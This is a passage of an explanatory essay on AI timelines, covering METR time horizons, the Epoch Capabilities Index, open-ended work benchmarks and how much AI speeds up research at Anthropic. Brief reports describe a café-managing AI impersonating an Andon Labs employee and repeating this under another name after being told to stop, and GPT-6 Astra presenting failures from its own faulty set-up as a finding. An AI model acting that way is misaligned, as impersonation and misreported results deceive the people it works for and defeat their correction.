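A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 16-hour tasks to month-long ones takes log<sub>2</sub>(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. Starting from March 2026, AI would get there in spring 2027 if task length doubles every four months, and in early 2028 if it doubles every seven.

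Uncertainty about the starting point shifts the projected date by less than a year. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 8.5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the faster trend reaches month-long tasks in August 2027. If it was 55 hours, the top of the interval, the trend reaches them in autumn 2026, which the November results make unlikely. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months gives a date in the middle of 2027.

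The choice of milestone makes a bigger difference. Todd gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of one hour, a twelfth of its 50% horizon. At four months per doubling, that gap alone adds about 14 months. The table uses the one-hour figure, from February 2026, for the 80% rows and Mythos Preview's 16 hours for the 50% rows.

| Milestone | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, 50% success | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
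| Year-long tasks, 50% success | Summer 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Month-long tasks, 80% success | Summer 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Year-long tasks, 80% success | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2032 |

The later dates are the least secure, because they depend on the trend continuing through the years when growth in computing power will probably slow. The faster trend might also fade sooner, because the reinforcement learning that probably drove it can't keep growing faster than total compute for long. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

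Many people instead expect horizons to start growing faster than exponentially. They argue that the planning and error correction needed for a task lasting several weeks should also be enough for one lasting several months. A commenter on Todd's article objected that a junior programmer who can build a large feature alone can't necessarily plan and guide a million-line project. Longer tasks may therefore need new skills as well as more persistence.

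### How much of the trend is an effect of the measurement

Errors in the human completion times affect the horizons more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), redid the analysis to include uncertainty in those times, for example from failed attempts and tasks that no contractor finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move a forecast by about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. The doubling time could change as well if the contractors METR used for harder tasks were more skilled than those it used for easier ones, but this bias remains untested.

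The dates in the table also depend on the choice of curve. In a note on its modelling, METR (2026) tried several reasonable alternatives, and most of them lowered the recent 50% horizons and often raised the 80% ones. That would make the date in the first row later and the date in the last row earlier.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, but rose steadily at shorter and longer lengths. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models passed through the two-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may explain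 some of the apparent speed-up around 2024. It can't explain the later growth from one hour to 12 in a year, which was all in the range where difficulty rose steadily.

### A broader index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from about 40 benchmarks, including mathematics as well as coding, into one score. A statistical model estimates each AI's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results. Epoch AI can therefore compare AI systems that never took the same tests, and keep using the scale when old benchmarks become too easy. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

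A single score hides differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra gets 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 is ahead with 167. The software score is probably more relevant to forecasting automated AI research.

Progress on the index also appears to have sped up in 2024. Wiblin dates the change to September, when the first reasoning models appeared, and says progress has been two to three times faster since then. Todd reports that Epoch AI dates the faster trend from early 2024. If the earlier date is right, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. Other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration.

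Time horizons also suggest that progress has sped up, though perhaps gradually. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. The two measures aren't fully independent, since both depend partly on coding, but it would be odd for both to show a faster trend if nothing had changed. Progress may have sped up again since then. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that progress at Anthropic since October 2025 has been roughly twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half.

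Any estimate of how much progress has accelerated assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, and we can't check that independently. No particular score corresponds to AGI, either. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of the index in November 2026 both fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees. The index is therefore better for comparing rates of progress than for predicting dates.

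### From long tasks to full automation

The dates in the table don't predict when AGI, or even an Automated Coder, will arrive, because METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that software can check. Programming is also one of AI's strongest skills, since developers can train it on this kind of automatic feedback. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and using a computer's ordinary screen interface, although the data were weaker and the time horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

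The human comparison also makes the AI look more capable, because METR's contractors had never seen the code before. Wiblin thinks an employee who knew the code well could do some of these tasks in a tenth of the time. If that were true of all the tasks, every horizon would be ten times too long as a measure of what AI could take over from experienced staff. The trend would then reach each milestone 3.3 doublings later, or about 13 months at the faster rate.

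A company can't replace its engineers with an AI that fails at half of their work, and repeated attempts don't help with the tasks it never gets right. Even an 80% success rate is low for many jobs. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of around ten seconds. That estimate is very weak, since a few faulty tasks would be enough to produce it, which is partly why METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. But it does show that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to how well AI can do work that has to be right nearly every time.

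OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' use of agents, published in November 2026 in *Research acceleration* (2026), give some idea of the combined effect. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models), as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

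At 80% success the difference is larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data (about 16 minutes) and 41 times as long as those in Google's (about nine minutes). The extrapolated and internal horizons aren't directly comparable, because the extrapolated ones are converted from scores on the Epoch index, and employees choose which work to give the AI. The difference probably also includes some of the advantage that experienced staff have over newcomers, so adding the two corrections together would count part of that advantage twice.

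If a 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would delay each milestone by five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate, which is a fairly modest correction. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts. If that continues, the error in dates projected from METR's trend will grow each year, and adding a fixed delay won't correct it. Four months of data from one company is too little to tell whether the slower growth will continue.

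Full automation of AI research also takes more than software engineering. Researchers must choose experiments and interpret the results, and AI still does worse than people on METR's new tasks of this kind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). As AI takes over the coding, this work becomes a larger share of what the staff do. The time-horizon trend is decent evidence about when AI will be able to carry out long, well-defined programming projects, but predicting when it could replace the researchers requires separate evidence.

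### Whether longer horizons cost more computation

Reasoning models produce far more text per task than their predecessors, which led some to suspect that AI was completing longer tasks because developers were spending more computation on every answer. Unlike better training, which is a one-time cost, this extra computation has to be paid for at every use. If each doubling in task length made AI more expensive relative to people, AI would eventually cost more than a human professional on the longest tasks it could do. Wiblin argued in January 2026 that more than half of the gains during 2025 might have come from spending more computation per answer.

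Wiblin largely withdrew that argument in July, after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed costs on METR's tasks. As the tasks got longer, the cost of having AI complete them successfully stayed at around 3% of the cost of paying a person. The models' chains of reasoning had become hundreds or thousands of times longer, mainly because the models were doing much bigger jobs, which would also take a person longer. Models now also write somewhat more for the same task, but a lower price per word has offset some of the added cost. Todd gives an even lower figure for an everyday case, about $0.30 for AI to do an hour-long coding task that would cost $30 with a person.

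This is one analysis of one benchmark, and its costs are for the kind of work AI does most efficiently, but it is still good evidence that AI is not about to become too expensive for longer software tasks. When AI costs 3% as much as a person, a company could use about 30 times as much computation on an important problem before the costs were equal. The extra computation might make some abilities available sooner, but the gain would come only once and could be small, because both people and AI benefit less and less from thinking longer about the same problem.

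## Performance on open-ended work and the abilities that may be missing

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and answers that software can check. The best current argument for a slow path to AGI is that AI improves fastest at this kind of work, while most jobs consist largely of other kinds of work. Wiblin gives the example of a chief executive, who has to work out what deserves attention, deals with odd problems as they come up, and may never learn whether a decision was right.

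### Why training favours work that software can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs software that can score a model's attempts quickly and in large numbers. If a program's tests run in a minute, a developer can collect thousands of scores in an afternoon. A business strategy may take years to show results, which also depend on rivals and luck, and nobody can rerun those years with a different strategy. Wiblin says that METR and others have found that the density of feedback is probably the best single predictor of where AI will improve fastest. Cotra's horizon length was an attempt to quantify the same difficulty.

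AI is ahead in coding partly because AI companies have worked harder on it than on any other skill. Programmers are expensive, and AI that can program helps the companies with their own research. They could shift that effort to other skills, but they would still need a source of feedback.

One candidate is an AI grader that marks work against a list of criteria. This would make feedback easy to get for almost any desk job, if the grader can recognise good work. Hong found that current models tend to rate their own output above better work by people, so training a model on such marks might mostly reinforce what it already produces.

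Training on checkable tasks may also improve performance on tasks that are harder to check. If this effect is weak, AI will become superhuman at programming but stay mediocre at running a small business. If it is strong, more of the current training might be enough for both. AI companies may know from their own experiments how strong the effect is, but they have not published this.

### Tests that come closer to a whole job

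The table lists the tests that produce a score, roughly from the most clearly defined work to the least.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Single, well-defined tasks from 44 occupations | Best models beat a professional's answer about 40% of the time (September 2025) | Graders prefer the professional's answer less than 5% of the time (mid-2026) |
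| Epoch AI's trial | Tasks from the organisation's own work | Best models met 65% of the criteria (October 2026) | Best model met 82%, but none reached the standard for staff on any task (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | 2.5% done to a professional standard (October 2025) | 16.1% (July 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of office work, from thousands of disorganised files | None, as the test is new | About 3% of tasks fully completed (mid-2026) |
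| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $1,000 at the end (mid-2025) | About $10,000 (mid-2026) |

OpenAI created GDPval with professionals who had 14 years' experience on average. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes one task, in which the AI plays a police firearms trainer writing a formal report for the chief of police on buying new rifles. The two results in the table are not quite comparable, because people graded the answers in 2025 and AI systems graded the later ones. Still, less than a year earlier AI graders had preferred the human answers, so the models have improved. A bigger limitation is that somebody has already decided that the chief needs a report and what it is for, and in many jobs making these decisions is the difficult part.

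In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) make a different objection to GDPval, that it chooses fields by their share of the economy. Their test has 206 tasks from eleven fields where they expect AI to matter most, including chip design, law and AI research, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That is a sensible way to track the leading models, but it is a weaker measure of how close AI is to doing most jobs.

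The Remote Labor Index tests AI models on whole projects of the kind that clients pay freelancers for, in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. Import AI (2026) reports July scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's score leaves out a few projects, but it would still be 14.6% if the model had failed all of them, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Some failures were hard to spot. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the building, but the three-dimensional model it was supposed to show remained flawed.

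AA-Briefcase covers fields such as product management and industry strategy, and its tasks involve people who want conflicting things. Fable 5 got everything right in 3% of the tasks, but it did many parts of them well.

In Vending-Bench 2, the AI buys stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers. Its creators think a good human player could finish with more than $60,000. The best strategy is to persuade suppliers to almost give the stock away, then sell only high-margin items such as family-sized bags of crisps. This is a rather strange approach, and models rarely rethink their overall plan enough to find it. Some recent models also score worse because their developers trained them to behave more ethically, while ruthless play earns more money in this game. A lower score therefore doesn't always mean worse business sense.

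The AI Village gives groups of models real projects that involve real people. The models have raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise, and organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. Wiblin was unimpressed by this record, but it is an improvement on earlier models, which lost track of what they were doing and made no progress without human help. The more recent ones mostly spend too long planning.

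Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, has taken tests of open-ended work furthest by putting AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The café's AI manager, Mona, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to seat customers outside, using a floor plan it had made up. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café that cannot cook them, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering the day's food. When it applied for an alcohol licence, it posed as an Andon Labs employee. After the company caught this and told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

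In two months the café sold about $10,400 worth of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Losses like these are weak evidence about AI, since most cafés that people open also fail. Mona's mistakes are more informative because few of them involved a hard problem.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

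The most informative of these tests may be the one Epoch AI ran on itself, because the people judging the results knew what good work in their jobs looked like. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the trial as AI improves. In the first trial, the researcher Anson Ho found that AI agents failed all of his tasks, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

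In October 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

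Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting an average of 65% of the criteria for human staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean the work is 65% automated, because the models may have met the easier criteria. The models could suggest promising research topics, for example, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

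The models could operate the software well enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at Epoch AI, the models lacked judgement about what to do with the software.

By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65%, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable's 17-point rise from one version to the next is large and does not suggest that progress on untidy work has stalled. Hong reports that two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but that on research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings.

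The finding that no model met the standard on any task also slightly understates what AI can do. Epoch AI had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If tasks are removed from the test once AI can do them, the score will always understate how well AI does the job as a whole.

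The remaining failures are becoming harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He writes that the model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts. His definition leaves out most jobs, in which computer work is only one task among many.

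### Why nobody can say whether the gap is closing

AI is getting better at both tidy and untidy work. For a forecast, what matters is which is improving faster, and the answer changes with the scale. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index show this well, because their results come from about the same period. If graders now prefer the AI's answer 95% of the time, the two tests compare as follows:

| Way of measuring progress | GDPval (40% to 95%) | Remote Labor Index (2.5% to 16.1%) | Faster |
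|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 55 | 14 | Tidy work |
| Growth in the success rate | 2.4 times | 6.4 times | Untidy work |
| Growth in successes per failure | 29 times | 7 times | Tidy work |

None of these is the correct scale. A score that starts at 40% cannot grow sixfold, and one that starts at 2.5% will gain few points at first even if the underlying ability is improving quickly. Time horizons avoid this problem by measuring every task in hours of human work, but people can only be timed on tasks with a clear end, which running a shop does not have.

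The data are also thin. The AI Village has changed its models, projects and software over time, AA-Briefcase has results from only one date, and Andon Labs has one café. Wiblin suspects that progress on untidy work is slower, and says the models have gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure". But he considers the question open, and one of the most important in forecasting. If Andon Labs' businesses began to compete successfully with ones that people run, he would take that as strong evidence that AI was close to doing entire jobs.

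### The abilities said to be missing

Some people think a shortage of feedback does not fully explain why current models struggle with open-ended work. They think the models also lack a basic ability that more training of the same kind will not supply. The ability most often suggested is continual learning. An employee gets better at a job by doing it, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed once its developer releases it. The model can keep notes or reread a record of what happened, but it starts the next task with the same network. Other suggestions are the ability to learn from a few examples, as people do, and the ability to have original insights.

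In a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that continual learning is an important ability that language models lack. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners, sending each one away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in an interview that AI agents did not really work. He listed continual learning among the abilities they lacked and thought it would take about a decade to fix all the shortcomings.

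Two months later, after trying the newest coding agents, Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin calls this a complete reversal, which seems too strong. Karpathy had changed his mind about whether agents were useful for programming, but he did not say when they would be able to do a whole job, so his new statement does not replace the ten-year forecast.

He had changed his mind because of the generation of agents that began with Claude Opus 4.5, which could carry out sizeable software projects from a short description. As far as outsiders can tell, their developers had not solved continual learning or any of the other supposed obstacles. More data, computing power and reinforcement learning had simply made each step more reliable. In long tasks, this makes so much difference that it can look like a new ability from the outside. If a project takes 100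 steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of its projects, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish 90%.

This is good evidence that long tasks are possible without a breakthrough. It is weaker evidence about untidy work, because the projects were software. Some of the failures in the tests look like failures to learn. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, and Hong and colleagues list picking up patterns from examples among the things models did worse. Mona impersonated someone a second time after the company had told it to stop, which an employee who wanted to keep the job would be unlikely to do.

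Results from games are more favourable. Epoch AI had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game with long chains of decisions, and its sequel. The sequel came out only in 2026, so the models' training data contains much less about it. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest setting, so it was evidently doing more than repeating memorised advice about the original. Top human players, who had also had only months to learn the sequel, win about 95%.

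Patel has changed his forecast more than his view of what models lack. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. (His standard is AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is closer to Top-Expert-Dominating AI.) Less than two weeks later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, and still thought the missing learning abilities made models less productive. The two positions are compatible if AI can automate AI research without those abilities. Progress would then speed up so much that AI matched human experts in every field soon afterwards, presumably because the automated researchers had found ways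 to supply the missing abilities.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the people who revised their forecasts that month were responding to evidence they should have acted on much earlier. In Patel's case, much of that evidence came from mathematics.

### Mathematics as evidence

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It was an ordinary language model with no special training in mathematics and no mathematical software. It listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture and tried them until one worked. Mathematicians said that no person had disproved it earlier because most of them believed the conjecture and were trying to prove it, the disproof needed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics, and the work was extremely tedious. One mathematician had started on the same approach and given up.

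Wiblin was not much impressed by this in July, because AI companies train models heavily on mathematics. He was even a little surprised that the models had not achieved more, but that complaint is now out of date. In October an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each. Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that in November, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of its AI's proof of another, the Yang–Mills problem. The written version is 1,147 pages long.

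After this, it is very hard to argue that language models can only repeat what people have already written. But they may still be better at answering questions than at finding them. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, so lacking it is less of a limit than it sounds.

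This provides little direct evidence about running a café. Mathematics is the extreme case of checkable work, since software can check a formal proof line by line, and the feedback argument predicts success there. A better grasp of fluid equations would not have prevented Mona's mistakes. Even between two checkable fields, skill seems to carry over only partly. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics but only a few points behind it in software engineering.

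Mathematics is more relevant to AI research, and Patel bases his forecast on that connection. He thinks mathematicians care about most conjectures because the proofs might lead to new ideas, so solving a long list of them is worth less than it appears. AI companies, by contrast, want methods that make training cheaper or models better, and care little whether anyone understands why they work. Persistence and wide reading, which served AI well in mathematics, should therefore be even more valuable to these companies. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many already knew about its main ingredient.

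The comparison with mathematics works best for ideas that a small experiment can test. A proof is either valid or not, but a training method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and finding out can take a great deal of computing power. Researchers also have to notice when an experiment has gone wrong, which GPT-6 Astra failed to do at Epoch AI when it treated a fault in its own set-up as a discovery. AI research therefore falls somewhere between proving a theorem and running a café, and results in mathematics are decent evidence about only some of it.

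Even if AI takes over AI research, messy work could delay the next step. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines often expect the delay at this stage, because AI would need data from fields outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering that large-scale training requires. This would make experiments much easier, but he doubts it would produce dramatically different models.

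In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. But he expects that by some time in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Steam sells tens of thousands of games, far too many for developers to train AI on each one, so the video game prediction would directly test how well skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

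## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Kokotajlo's and Patel's short timelines depend on AI speeding up AI research. Several groups have tried to measure the current speedup. The best-designed study tested AI tools from early 2025 on ordinary programming. The most direct study of a leading AI company relies on evidence that the company kept secret.

### Trials with software developers

In 2025 METR published a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. It involved 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks their projects needed, such as bug fixes, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

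Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Because of random assignment, the slowdown can't be explained by people choosing to use AI on the harder tasks. But the sample was only 16 people, and the 95% interval ran from tasks taking about 2% longer to 39% longer. These programmers also knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and they accepted fewer than half of its suggestions. The 19% slowdown is very weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is more relevant, because most later evidence on productivity comes from asking people.

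METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers about 4% less, though neither result ruled out zero effect. When METR reported the new data in February 2026, it thought the true speed-up was probably larger. Some programmers had refused to join because they would have had to do some of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and these were probably the tasks where it helped most. Some participants also ran several agents at once while doing something else, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

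Surveys are easier to run than trials. In a May 2026 survey, METR asked people about the value of their work as well as their speed, because it expected speed to overstate the benefit. Someone who uses AI to finish a task in a tenth of the time gains little if the task was barely worth doing. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times. The first trial found AI slowing people down at around that time, although the two groups did different work.

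### What Anthropic's staff produce

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer there added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code and not their quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work, but Anthropic would hardly have paid anyone to do it.

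Quality is a concern with AI-written code. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. Anthropic counts only code that it accepted, which is a stricter standard than passing tests. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

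In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's work on how people overestimate these gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests, among other improvements, having an outside party survey or interview employees and managers. METR (2026) also criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, for using a small sample, offering answer options that were too coarse, and counting a missing answer as a "no".

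### If coding is only half the work

Even a correct figure for coding would not give the speed-up of research, because researchers also read, think, plan experiments and wait for results. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of time that the faster part used to take, and s is how many times faster it has become. If coding took half of a researcher's time and is now eight times as fast, research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, p / s would fall to zero and research would go only twice as fast, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Anthropic has already run into this problem. Its engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue.

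In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa used the eightfold figure to argue that this limit is too low. If every piece of research needed fixed amounts of code and other work, and each used to take half of researchers' time, then eliminating coding time would let them do twice as much of the other work. They would need only twice as much code, not eight times as much. So either most of the extra code is nearly useless, or researchers can partly replace other work with code, for example by testing ten ideas instead of spending a week deciding which one to test.

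Economists often model partial replacement with a Cobb-Douglas function, which here multiplies the square root of the amount of code by the square root of the amount of other work. In this model, eight times the code with the same amount of other work produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa concludes more cautiously that coding agents alone plausibly make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

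The result depends heavily on what share of working time coding used to take. In the same model, eight times the code gives twice the research if coding took a third of the time, but only 1.7 times if it took a quarter. The model also assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old. If engineers now try many more ideas in code but don't find more good ones, the gain is much smaller.

### Choosing what to try next

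How much the non-coding half matters depends on whether AI can take over some of it too. Anthropic's evidence is strongest where a person has already set the goal. For each new model, the company runs a test in which Claude has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. (The starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, so these figures do not apply to real training runs.)

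Claude can also choose its own experiments when somebody supplies a problem and a way to score the answers. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open question in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But their method did not transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells, and setbacks like this slow AI research.

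The most direct test of research judgement used records of Anthropic researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged Opus 4.5's suggestions better than what the researcher had done 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

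The researcher had chosen poorly in all of these cases, so the model's 64% win rate doesn't show that it has better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the model won only about 20%. If every research decision resembled one of these two groups, about two-thirds would have to be poor for the model to match the researchers overall. The 20% result does show that the judge doesn't automatically prefer Claude's answers. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative than either percentage.

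### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Timelines depend on company-wide progress, and METR tried to measure it directly. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal records on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude for the analysis.

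According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR said that 1.3 times or three times the old rate would not be surprising. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that not everyone on METR's team agreed.

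The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Since October 2025, scores on the internal index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, which amounts to nearly two years of the old progress in one year. METR's estimates depend on the method:

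| Method | Speed of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, according to Brinsa, so the public data can't rule out a speed-up as small as 10%.

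METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also noted that Anthropic's models score near the maximum on more and more of the benchmarks, which makes differences between them harder to measure.

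METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounts for "perhaps" 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher there said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

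For now, AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life". Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### The evidence Anthropic withheld

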